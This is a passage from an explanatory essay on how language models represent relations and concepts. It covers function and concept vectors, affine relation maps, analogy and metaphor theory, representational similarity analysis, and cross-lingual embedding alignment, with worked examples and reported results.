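The effect of adding the vector falls sharply to almost nothing in the late layers, presumably because the layers that would have used it have already run. This suggests that the vector starts a procedure that later layers carry out. If it were simply a step towards the answer, adding it near the end of the network should work as well as adding it earlier.

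The other reason comes from converting function vectors directly into word scores. The vector for capital cities favours "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so it may work just by making every capital more likely. To test this, the researchers built new vectors that favour the same top 100 words by the same amounts. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities. Making the right kind of word more likely therefore seems to explain much of the effect for capitals but very little of it for antonyms. When the new antonym vector matched the scores of the whole vocabulary, accuracy recovered to 39.6%, so this argument is weaker than the one from late layers.

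Function vectors can sometimes be added together. From GPT-J, the researchers extracted vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first. They then computed

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy.

With this vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in 60% of cases. It did so in 32% of cases when given ten examples instead, and in 15% with a function vector extracted from such examples. The same arithmetic gave the antonym of the last word in only 7% of cases. The researchers suggest that adding vectors works when the tasks use complementary mechanisms, such as one that selects a word and another that transforms it.

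### Changing the format of the question

An abstract representation of "antonym" should stay the same when the language or format of the question changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether this holds for function vectors in two Llama and two Qwen models. They presented each of seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural) in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

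The function vectors failed the test because, for the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. The vectors clustered mainly by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a question type in Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers then looked for heads that represent a relation similarly across formats. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These vectors grouped mainly by relation, though the format still had some effect. None of the top five heads for concept vectors were among the top five for function vectors in any of the four models.

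They also gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". On its own, the model leaned towards the French translation, at 49%, and gave "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest effect of function vector | Effect of concept vector on "sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | +49 points |
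| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | +35 points |

"Su" is the start of *sucré*, French for "sweet". So the function vectors carried the language or format of their source into the answer, while the concept vectors pushed towards the English antonym each time. When the researchers put the ambiguous prompts in Spanish, concept vectors from English examples favoured the Spanish antonym. This suggests that concept vectors strengthen the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

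However, concept vectors help the model perform a task when the prompt already contains some examples of the relation, but do very little when it contains none. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the parts of the model that represent a relation most abstractly are mostly not the parts that make it perform the task. Concept vectors might detect the relation and function vectors apply it, or the two might be independent, with one as a backup. The experiments don't show which is true.

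I think the near-right angles are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the different parts perpendicular to each other. Then two vectors for the same relation in different formats have a cosine similarity of 1/10, while two for different relations in the same format have a cosine similarity of 9/10. This is close to the reported pattern, even though the relation part is identical in every format.

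The researchers' own patching results also suggest some overlap. When they moved a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples, the probability of the right answer rose by up to 0.23. The reverse transfer raised it by only 0.02. So these heads seem to carry some information that works in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the formats would better test how much they share.

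Some relations may lack a stable vector of either kind. In an earlier study of two Llama models, Opiełka found stable concept vectors for "antonym" and "category", but not for "previous" and "next". The "next" tasks included giving the day after Monday and finding the item that follows an asterisk in a list. No head scored above 0.16 for keeping "previous" and "next" stable across such tasks, while the highest score for the verbal relations was 0.75.

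The larger model still answered 98% of the questions about familiar sequences and 62% of those about items next to a marker. When the task was to continue a pattern of letters, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with an alphabet reordered by ten or more permutations. This fits the idea that it had memorised particular sequences and had no general concept of "next".

But the measure could detect only linear similarities, and Opiełka acknowledges that the models might represent these relations nonlinearly. The tasks also differ in more than format, because a model has to recall a sequence to find the day after Monday, while the item after an asterisk is already in the prompt. A network could reasonably represent these as two separate relations, even though English uses the same word for both.

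### Relations as affine maps

So far, we have looked at vectors that indicate which relation to apply. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what the model does to the input when it applies one. They proposed that for many relations, the calculation is approximately an affine map:

output ≈ W·input + b,

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If W leaves its input unchanged, this reduces to adding one fixed step, as in the word-vector analogies. Other choices of W can stretch, rotate or reflect the input, which allows relations that a fixed step can't represent.

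For example, suppose the first coordinate of a vector gives warmth from 0 to 10 and the second identifies the subject, with 3 for water. Icy water is at (1, 3) and boiling water at (9, 3). Let W reverse the sign of the first coordinate and keep the second, and let b be (10, 0). Icy water then goes to (−1, 3) + (10, 0) = (9, 3), and boiling water goes to (−9, 3) + (10, 0) = (1, 3). Applying the map twice gives the original vector, as it should for "opposite of". Similarly, "the next day" can be represented by a matrix that rotates the circle of weekdays by one seventh of a turn.

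To estimate W for a relation such as "plays the instrument", the researchers took the activation vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". They calculated how small changes to the first vector would affect the second. These rates of change make up W, and b is the output minus W times the input. They averaged W and b over eight examples and multiplied W by a constant because it tended to underestimate how much the output changed.

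This linear approximation is always good close to the example, even if the calculation is far from linear. Near 3, x² is roughly 6x − 9. At 3.1, this gives 9.6 when the true value is 9.61, but at 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. So a map built from eight musicians needs to be tested on other musicians.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the full model's answer for more than half of the subjects. Replacing W with a fixed step made the approximation worse, so these relations generally involve more than adding a vector. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for changes in word form, W without b does nearly as well as the full map. That result covers GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the study didn't test whether the maps reflect causes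 within the model.

A linear map fits some relations badly even though they look equally simple, such as the one from a company to its chief executive. The frequency effect mentioned earlier may explain this, since relations such as country–capital tend to be linear when their two sides often appear together. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues found no linear structure in GPT-J or OLMo 7B for relations whose two sides rarely appear together, such as company and chief executive.

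The two relations have much the same logical form, since each takes one item and returns another. If frequency is the cause, linear structure depends partly on how often particular pairs appear in the training data, and learning the relation in general isn't enough to produce it. But the relations differ in other ways too. For example, chief executives change more often than capitals. The failure to find a linear map could also mean that the method was unsuitable.

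An affine map also doesn't fully explain how the model stores the relation, because it summarises the combined effect of many layers for a prompt that already asks for a particular relation. By a middle layer, the vector for "Miles Davis" already contains information about the trumpet, and the same kind of map did much worse when the researchers applied it to the initial word vectors. For facts like this one, applying the relation may largely mean reading out one of the many things that earlier layers have added to the subject's vector.

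### Which item has which role

A relation such as "warmer than" takes two inputs, but a plain sum of feature vectors doesn't record which item has which role. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas survey ways in which a network could represent these roles.

One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding them. For items x and y, the network could store

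r = Ax + By,

where A and B are two different matrices. Let tea be (1, 0) and coffee be (0, 1). Suppose that A copies the warmer drink into the first two of four places, and B copies the cooler one into the last two. "The tea is warmer than the coffee" then becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and the reverse becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The places needn't be separate in this way, since random matrices in a high-dimensional space also keep the roles nearly perpendicular. Attention heads do something similar when they transform information from one position and add it to another.

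This would complicate the search for a concept's direction. Tea now has one vector as the warmer drink and another as the cooler one, and a sparse autoencoder would probably list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They might help explain why the best vector for reading a concept is often not the best one for steering. A probe could rely on one copy, or a mixture of both, when a later layer weights the two copies differently.

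They also list several other ways in which a network could record roles:

- **Differences between tokens:** The relation is in how two vectors differ, so neither contains it alone. In BERT, an early transformer, a fixed linear map makes the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Affine maps between the vectors of two tokens also belong here.
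- **Pointers:** One token's vector includes the position of another token, much as a computer program can store a memory address.
- **Shared identifiers:** Two tokens belong together if part of their vectors carries the same label. In "the tea is in the blue cup and the coffee is in the red one", the vectors for "tea" and "blue" might share one label. The label can be arbitrary, so a probe or sparse autoencoder may find nothing meaningful in it.
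- **Tensor products:** The network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. With tea at (1, 0) and coffee at (0, 1), this gives a two-by-two table with a 1 at the top right for one order and at the bottom left for the other. Vectors with n entries need n² products, so practical versions have to compress the table.
- **Binary vectors:** With vectors of zeros and ones, the network can shuffle the entries of the second and record where it differs from the first. Reliable storage this way requires extremely long vectors.

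Studies of transformers have found what look like pointers and shared identifiers. The evidence for tensor products is mixed. There are some signs of them in recurrent networks, but the results for CLIP, a model that connects images with text, are largely negative.

The same problem limits what we can do by adding function vectors. "Double it, then add one" turns 3 into 7, while "add one, then double it" turns 3 into 8. Adding a vector for doubling to a vector for adding one gives the same sum in both cases, so the sum can't specify the order. The network would need some way to mark which task comes first.

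### What the vector and the weights each contribute

For the relations that these methods handle well, the vector selects a procedure and the weights carry it out. If we keep the query "France" and the weights fixed but replace the vector for capitals with one for languages, the answer should change from "Paris" to "French". The vector therefore helps determine the answer. This supports the weak version of the subcircuit account, in which circuits perform the computation but vectors still represent the concept.

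The word pairs must come from the weights. A function vector extracted from examples about heat and size also works for words that never appeared in those examples, so it can't contain a list of opposites. It is also too small to contain a general affine map. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the vector has 4,000 numbers, while the map's matrix W has 16 million. A simple map needs far fewer numbers, but other parts of the network still have to apply it to a word.

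Much less is known about what these other parts are. Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain how the model forms or uses a task vector. Todd and colleagues identify heads that carry the vector, and some of the same heads predict the next role in the ABA and ABB sequences described earlier. But neither group traces the computation that turns "clean" into "dirty". Even if a vector from comparisons between drinks made a model compare stars correctly, the weights might still contain a separate procedure for each subject.

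## What it would mean to map one concept onto another by analogy

Suppose a model has one procedure for comparing the warmth of drinks and another for comparing the warmth of stars, with no "warmer" vector that works for both. It could still treat warmth as a single concept by matching parts of its representation of drinks to parts of its representation of stars. People do this when they use an analogy. Psychologists and linguists had theories of how analogy works long before anyone looked for it in a language model, and these theories help define the mapping account.

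### Analogies, metaphors and similarities

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, analysed the comparison between an atom and the solar system. It pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. The solar system is the base, the domain we already know about, and the atom is the target. Gentner separates attributes, which belong to one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). To interpret an analogy, we then follow three rules:

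1. Drop the attributes.
2. Try to keep the relations.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system.

The last rule, which Gentner calls systematicity, explains why "more massive than" carries over to the atom but "hotter than" doesn't. Both relations hold between the sun and a planet, and they have the same logical form. But mass is tied to attraction, distance and revolution. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Heat has no part in this system. So whether "hotter than" belongs in an analogy depends on which other relations carry over with it.

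An analogy differs from a literal similarity, such as the one between our solar system and another star system, where many attributes match as well as relations. It also differs from an abstraction, such as "the hydrogen atom is a central force system", which applies a general structure that has no attributes to drop. In a neural network, we might expect literally similar items to share many features and an abstraction to have its own representation, but an analogy needs neither.

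Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement that people align matching relations and pair objects that play the same role in them. The pairing should be one-to-one, and when two relations match, the things they relate should match too. If "revolves around" holds in both domains, the thing that revolves in one should correspond to the thing that revolves in the other. An analogy also suggests inferences. Someone who thinks of electric current as flowing water might guess that a thin wire, like a narrow pipe, lets less current through.

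Lakoff and Johnson made a related claim about everyday language, that we understand some concepts partly in terms of others. One of their examples is "more is up", as when we say that a temperature rises even though nothing has to move upwards. *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) describes such a metaphor as a mapping "in the mathematical sense". When we talk about love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their shared goals to destinations and their difficulties to obstacles. If the lovers say "we're stuck", we can work out their options from what travellers do with a stuck vehicle: get it moving again, stay in it or abandon it.

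Lakoff argues that a mapping is a fixed set of correspondences that people may or may not apply, not a process that turns inputs into outputs. He also describes mappings as partial and one-directional. For example, we describe love in terms of journeys, but seldom the reverse.

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman's idea of second-order isomorphism (1970) is that relations among mental representations should match relations among the things they represent, even if the representations don't resemble those things. The mental representation of a square needn't be square, they argued, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Cowley and colleagues apply this idea to two domains within one network. The vector for boiling water needn't resemble the one for 100 °C, as long as each has a similar position relative to the other vectors in its domain.

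### The formal condition

Let A and B be two domains, with a relation R among the items of A and a relation S among the items of B. A map F assigns an item of B to each item of A. It preserves the relation if, for all x and y in A,

R(x, y) holds exactly when S(F(x), F(y)) holds.

For example, R could be "is warmer than" among kinds of water and S could be "is higher than" among temperatures. If F pairs the items one-to-one and leaves none out, it is an isomorphism. A homomorphism must also preserve the relation but can send several items to the same one. Mathematicians often use "homomorphism" for a weaker condition, in which relations in A must carry over but B may contain extra ones. Cowley and colleagues assign both hail and snow a temperature of −5 °C, so their map from water words to temperatures is a homomorphism rather than an isomorphism. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in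 large language models*, considers homomorphism the better notion for neural networks, because there is no reason to forbid a system from representing the same thing twice.

A functor is a similar kind of map from category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and arrows can be chained together. A functor sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves the chains. For example, suppose a functor sends icy water to 1 °C and boiling water to 100 °C. If the arrow from icy to warm followed by the arrow from warm to boiling gives the arrow from icy to boiling, then the counterparts of the first two arrows must combine to take 1 °C to 100 °C.

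Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built an artificial task on this idea, typically with 20 invented items in two sets of ten. They gave every ordered pair within the first set a random relation label, then copied the labels to the corresponding pairs in the second set. A small transformer learned some of the correspondences between the sets and had to infer the rest. Calling the map between the sets a functor here means that the relations between objects have to match across them, which adds little to the condition above.

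### Any two sets can be matched

The formal condition is too easy to satisfy. We can pair a cat, a lion, a horse and a whale with four temperatures in any way, and then call one animal "warmer" than another whenever it is paired with the higher temperature. The mapping preserves this relation by construction. We could do the same with any two sets of equal size, so we learn nothing about a network from the mere fact that a mapping exists.

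To avoid this, researchers have to fix the relations before they look for a map, for example by calculating distances between activation vectors. A single ordering is still too weak a constraint, because if we rank four cars by price, we can always map them to four temperatures in the same order. Gentner's systematicity helps because a whole system of relations is much less likely to match by accident. In a related result, Minegishi and colleagues found that their model never learned to infer counterparts when there were only 100 relation labels instead of the usual 10,000. They suggest that the model needs varied relations to tell the items apart by their roles.

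Researchers should also choose the pairing in advance. There are 24 ways to pair four items with four others, but about 6.4 quadrillion ways to pair 18 with 18, so someone who kept only the best pairing would probably find an impressive match.

Finally, researchers need to restrict the kind of map they allow. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can usually send 18 vectors to any 18 targets exactly, even if the targets are in the wrong order. Cowley and colleagues avoid fitting a map partly because the fit can suggest structure that isn't there, a problem that also affects some causal tests. A rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so it can map one domain exactly onto another only if their arrangements already match. A more flexible map can still be informative if researchers fit it to some of the items and test it on others.

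### Comparing two arrangements

Representational similarity analysis compares two arrangements without fitting any map between them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it to neuroscience in 2008. The version that Cowley and colleagues use is easiest to follow with a small example. Suppose that a network represents four kinds of water and four temperatures by these vectors:

| Water | Vector | Temperature | Vector |
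|---|---|---|---|
| icy | (1, 0) | 1 °C | (0, 1) |
| cool | (4, 0) | 15 °C | (0, 3) |
| warm | (6, 1) | 35 °C | (−1, 5) |
| boiling | (7, 5) | 100 °C | (−6, 6) |

We start with the differences between items in the same domain, which Cowley and colleagues call moves. The move from icy to boiling water is (7, 5) − (1, 0) = (6, 5), and the move from 1 °C to 100 °C is (−6, 5). Taking differences removes whatever the two items have in common. If every water vector contained an extra (10, 0) that meant "water", the moves would stay the same.

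Four items give six moves from colder to warmer. We then calculate the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every two moves in the same domain. For example, the moves from icy to cool, (3, 0), and from icy to warm, (5, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.981, so their distance is 0.019. The table gives the distances for water above the diagonal and those for the matching temperatures below it.

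| | icy→cool | icy→warm | icy→boiling | cool→warm | cool→boiling | warm→boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icy→cool | – | 0.019 | 0.232 | 0.106 | 0.486 | 0.757 |
| icy→warm | 0.030 | – | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.327 | 0.572 |
| icy→boiling | 0.360 | 0.193 | – | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.193 |
| cool→warm | 0.106 | 0.024 | 0.084 | – | 0.156 | 0.349 |
| cool→boiling | 0.553 | 0.349 | 0.027 | 0.200 | – | 0.043 |
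| warm→boiling | 0.804 | 0.572 | 0.121 | 0.386 | 0.035 | – |

Each domain now has 15 distances, which we rank from smallest to largest. The largest distance in both domains is between the first step (icy to cool) and the last (warm to boiling). Six of the 15 pairs have the same rank in both domains, and the squared differences in rank add up to 34. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore

ρ = 1 − (6 × 34) / (15 × (15² − 1)) = 0.94.

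Using only ranks means that the result doesn't change if one domain's distances are stretched, as long as their order stays the same.

The two domains have nearly the same arrangement but share no direction for warmth. Every water move is within about 10 degrees of perpendicular to its counterpart, and the average cosine similarity between counterparts is −0.06. These angles don't affect ρ, because we calculated it by comparing moves only within the same domain.

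Wrong pairings can also have high correlations, because moves that start or end at the same item tend to be similar. Reversing the temperatures, so that icy water goes with 100 °C and boiling water with 1 °C, lowers the correlation only from 0.94 to 0.60. Cowley and colleagues therefore compare the intended pairing with random pairings rather than with zero. They shuffle the labels many times and count how often a random pairing does as well as the intended one. Here the intended pairing beats the other 23, so p = 1/24, or about 0.042. With only three items there would be six pairings, and p could not fall below 1/6, or about 0.17.

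The method cannot always distinguish the correct pairing from the reversed one. If both domains were evenly spaced along arcs of a circle, reversing one of them would give the same perfect correlation as the correct pairing. In that case, the analysis could show that the two scales have the same shape, but not which end of each is hot.

### Four grades of mapping

When researchers say that a network maps one domain onto another, they could mean any of these things:

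1. **A shared offset.** Adding one fixed vector to any item gives its counterpart.
2. **A matching arrangement.** The items have similar relations within each domain, but the domains need not share any direction.
3. **A map in the weights.** The network contains a computation that turns an item into its counterpart, and it applies this computation.
4. **Shared machinery.** After mapping, the network uses the same components to process both domains.

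Mapping by a shared offset is equivalent to the vector account. If F(x) = x + f, then F(y) − F(x) = (y + f) − (x + f) = y − x. So the difference between any two water words is the same vector as the difference between their temperatures, as in the word-vector analogies. Minegishi and colleagues report that their small transformer finds counterparts in roughly this way. A special symbol is used to request an item's counterpart, and as the model learns the task, the symbol's vector increasingly points from the item towards its counterpart. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

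They also say that the two sets become structurally aligned during training, but they measure this by adding up the squared distances between counterparts. That total can be large even when the arrangements match perfectly, because the two domains may lie far apart. Our water words and temperatures, for instance, don't share an offset, since the step from icy water to 1 °C is (−1, 1) and the step from boiling water to 100 °C is (−13, 1).

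A matching arrangement is the grade that differs most from the vector and subcircuit accounts, but on its own it doesn't do anything.

A map in the weights is a piece of computation, so this view is a form of the subcircuit account. In our example, the map could be a quarter turn, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x) and so sends the four water words to (0, 1), (0, 4), (−1, 6) and (−5, 7). Each of these points is closer to the right temperature than to any other. An attention head could use such a map, because it multiplies vectors by matrices before it compares them. Cowley and colleagues cite one known case, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found heads that align two distant manifolds before comparing them.

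A network could also have a map in its weights without a matching arrangement, by memorising pairs such as icy water with 1 °C and boiling water with 100 °C. But these pairs wouldn't help the network map a new word such as "scalding". A quarter turn could map the new word, provided that "scalding" has the right place among the other water words. Together, a simple map and a matching arrangement would let the network carry over relations that it never learned separately for the second domain, much as people draw inferences from an analogy.

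Shared machinery is the closest match to Lakoff's idea that we reason about love using our knowledge of journeys. When the network processes water words with a routine it learned for numbers, the routine is a subcircuit, and the mapping converts the words into a form the routine can use. If the network already represented warmth in the same format for both domains, it wouldn't need a mapping, and a shared direction with a circuit that reads it would be enough to explain the behavior.

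The mapping account also can't fully explain a concept. If the network treats boiling water as warmer than icy water because 100 °C is higher than 1 °C, it must already have some way to represent or compute "higher than" for temperatures. Similarly, Lakoff thinks that people's metaphorical understanding rests on understanding that isn't metaphorical. A mapping could explain how a concept spreads to new subjects, but the network still needs a vector or a circuit for the concept in at least one subject.

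### When a match isn't a mapping

Two arrangements can match because both reflect a third factor, such as word frequency. Suppose a network places words partly by how common they are. "Hot" is more common than "tepid", and 100 °C probably appears in more texts than 43 °C. If a researcher happens to pair common words with common temperatures, frequency alone could make the arrangements similar. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it breaks the pairing by frequency as well as the pairing by heat.

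One remedy is to make another table of distances, based only on frequency, and calculate how much of the match remains after accounting for frequency. Suppose the two domains' tables correlate at 0.6 with each other and each at 0.7 with the frequency table. The partial correlation is then (0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.22, so frequency would account for most of the match. But this works only for explanations that someone has thought to measure.

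Sometimes two domains match because both fit the same abstraction. *Argument is War* raises this problem for Lakoff and Johnson's theory, with chess as a possible alternative to war. "Attack", "defend", "strategy" and "retreat" suit chess about as well as war. A network's vectors for arguments and wars could therefore match because it represents both as contests, without linking them directly. Gentner would call this an abstraction, and a shared "contest" feature might explain it better than a mapping would.

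The third thing could also be heat itself. Two thermometers in the same room show the same temperature without being connected. Similarly, texts about water and texts about temperatures both reflect the same physical facts, so a network might learn the same arrangement separately from each. The match would then reflect real facts about warmth, but the network might never relate one domain to the other.

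Mallory would say that such a match doesn't yet represent anything, because relations between a network's internal states represent relations between things only if some operation in the network uses those relations. Attention heads can do this because they compute dot products between vectors at different positions. He contrasts them with recurrent networks, which have no operation that compares embeddings this way. *Second order isomorphism* makes a related point about the brain. It traces a difficulty with Shepard and Chipman's idea to the assumption that representations are static, and proposes that they take an active part in drawing analogies.

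Cowley and colleagues say their method can reveal a matching arrangement, but that only evidence about circuits can establish that a network uses it. If no component depends on the match between water words and temperatures, disrupting only that match would leave the network's answers unchanged. The match could still help a researcher predict where the network places a new water word, but it wouldn't explain how the network gets the answer that boiling water is warmer than icy water.

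## Whether distant subjects are arranged alike inside a network

Researchers found matching arrangements in word vectors long before they looked for them inside a single language model. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text. After they rotated their plots by hand, the numbers from one to five formed similar shapes in both languages, as did a few animals. They attributed this to languages sharing concepts grounded in the same world, where, for example, a cat is smaller than a dog.

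To test the idea, they took the 5,000 most frequent English words, looked up their translations, and fitted a matrix W to minimise the sum of ‖Wx − z‖², where x is the vector for an English word and z is the vector for its translation. They then multiplied the vectors of the next 1,000 words by W and took the Spanish word with the nearest vector as the translation. This gave the right word 33% of the time, against 13% for choosing the Spanish word with the most similar spelling. For Czech, the figures were 27% and 5%. With much more training text, accuracy for Spanish rose to 53%, even though synonyms counted as mistakes.

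An unrestricted matrix can stretch and flatten a space, so these results could overstate how well the arrangements match. But *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2015 finding by Chao Xing and colleagues that translation improved when the matrix could only rotate or reflect the space. Rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change how its points are arranged, so the two languages must have had roughly the same arrangement to begin with.

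### Translation without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues then found a map without using a dictionary. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped English vectors from vectors of the other language, and adjusted the map to make the two sets as hard to distinguish as possible while keeping it close to a rotation. If both clouds of points have the same irregular shape, the discriminator should fail only when the rotation is right. The researchers then selected pairs of frequent words that had become each other's nearest neighbours, used these pairs as a dictionary, and calculated the best rotation for them.

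This method translated 81.7% of English test words correctly into Spanish, 74.0% into German, 44.0% into Russian and 32.5% into Chinese. A rotation fitted to a dictionary of 5,000 words reached 81.4%, 73.5%, 51.7% and 42.7% for the same languages. For Spanish and German, the two languages closest to English, matching the shapes of the clouds therefore worked about as well as using the dictionary. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings (2017)* used the arrangements more directly, by searching for the pairing of words that made the distances within one language most similar to those within the other.

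Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried Conneau's method on more languages. They also tested a version that starts from words spelled the same in both languages.

| English to | No dictionary | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
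| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |

The zeros exaggerate the difference between the languages. A few identical words were enough to find a usable rotation for Greek, and about one run in ten found one without them. But the figures in the right-hand column also fall as the languages become less like English. Finnish and Estonian have more than ten grammatical cases each, so many of their word forms have no single English counterpart. Alignment between Finnish and Estonian reached 29.6% without a dictionary.

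Even English and Spanish word vectors are arranged only approximately alike. Søgaard and colleagues took ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and linked each word to its nearest neighbour in the same language. The links formed the same pattern in both languages in only one sample. A measure of how similar such patterns are had a correlation of 0.89 with translation accuracy across eight language pairs.

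Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, report that the distances between words match less closely across two languages when the languages are more distantly related. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of the vocabulary, such as the words around "multivitamins", and found that the maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were, so no single linear map fits the whole space. *IsoVec* (2022) added terms to the training objective that made two languages' spaces more alike, which allowed a linear map to work where earlier methods had failed. How well two spaces match therefore depends partly on how researchers train them.

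### Water and temperature

Boiling water and 100 °C are different things that share one property, unlike a word and its translation, which name the same concept. Cowley and colleagues asked whether a single language model arranges such distant subjects in the same way. They made steering vectors for 131 Celsius temperatures, 251 Fahrenheit temperatures and 18 water words in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

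The texts for the numbers used fixed sentences such as "The thermometer reads about −20 °C". For the water words, another language model wrote short scenes with ice, fog or hot water. The researchers checked that the thermometer texts contained no water words and the scenes contained no numerical temperatures, so the vectors couldn't match just because the texts mentioned both.

They placed the water words on three scales, running from ice to steam, from hail to steam, and from icy to boiling water, and assigned each word a temperature, such as 10 °C for fog. This gave 49 moves from colder to warmer. As in the earlier worked example, they compared every two moves within a domain, then calculated the rank correlation between the two tables of distances, with shuffled labels as the baseline. These are the results for layer 10:

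| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the arrangements | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average with shuffled labels | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Exceeded by 5% of shuffles | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average cosine similarity of matching moves | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The match is much better than chance (p ≤ 0.0002 for Celsius and p ≤ 0.001 for Fahrenheit), but it is partial, and shuffled labels produce half of the correlation. The Fahrenheit result is a useful check because it uses different numbers for the same temperatures, though the surrounding sentences are the same.

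Matching moves are almost perpendicular on average, which is evidence against a shared "warmer" direction but doesn't rule out one that makes up a small part of every move. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 among water moves and 0.24 among Celsius moves. Suppose the moves within each domain share a single "warmer" component and are otherwise unrelated. This component would account for √0.16 = 0.40 of the length of a water move and √0.24 = 0.49 of that of a Celsius move. If it were the same in both domains, matching moves would have a cosine similarity of about 0.40 × 0.49 = 0.20.

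The actual figure is about a third of that. By this rough calculation, the two domains' weak "warmer" directions are not identical, though they may overlap. The result is therefore evidence against a dominant shared direction, but not against a weaker one.

Cowley and colleagues also looked for shared features with a sparse autoencoder. They listed the 20 features that each concept activated most strongly compared with neutral text. "Boiling water" and 100 °C had none in common, and neither did "steam" and 105 °C. When a water word did share a feature with its temperature, the feature was generic. For example, ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet all shared one for winter weather and clothing. The average overlap between the lists was 0.016 for matching concepts and 0.012 for mismatched ones, both below the 1/39 (about 0.026) that a single shared feature gives. The autoencoder showed no common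 feature for "very hot", though sparse autoencoders miss some of what a model represents.

The vectors for the numbers did not steer the model very well. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Celsius vectors averaged between 0.19 and 0.50 across layers, compared with 1.09 to 1.70 for the water words. At layer 10, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5. Cowley and colleagues treat successful steering as a sign that a vector represents its concept accurately, so these low scores raise doubts about the Celsius vectors. But when the researchers removed the words and temperatures with the weakest vectors, the match in Celsius at layer 10 remained significant until they had removed more than 40% of the items.

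### Metaphors and professions

Three of Lakoff and Johnson's metaphors were a harder test because their domains share no physical quantity. For "argument is war", Cowley and colleagues matched 11 pairs, such as attack with criticise and weapon with evidence. They matched 12 for "ideas are food", such as digest with comprehend, and nine for "importance is size", ranging from microscopic with trivial to colossal with momentous. The vectors came from texts that used each word literally, so "attack" meant an armed assault and phrases like "attack her argument" never appeared.

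In Gemma, all three metaphors matched better than chance at all four layers tested. The researchers then repeated the analysis with OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, two models with 32 billion parameters each. The table lists the number of layers at which each match was significant.

| | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Celsius | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Temperature, Fahrenheit | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
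| Importance is size | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument is war | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas are food | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The result for the food metaphor is fragile even in Gemma. The vector for one of its pairs, swallow and accept, didn't steer at all at layer 10, and without this pair the match at that layer was no longer significant. The match for the war metaphor stayed significant at every layer without the weakest 30% of its pairs.

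In these metaphors, matching moves were slightly more related than in the temperature case. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.25 and exceeded the 95th percentile of shuffles for every metaphor at every layer. It was highest for importance and size, so the step from "small" to "huge" runs partly in the same direction as the step from "minor" to "important", as we would expect if the model had a general direction for magnitude.

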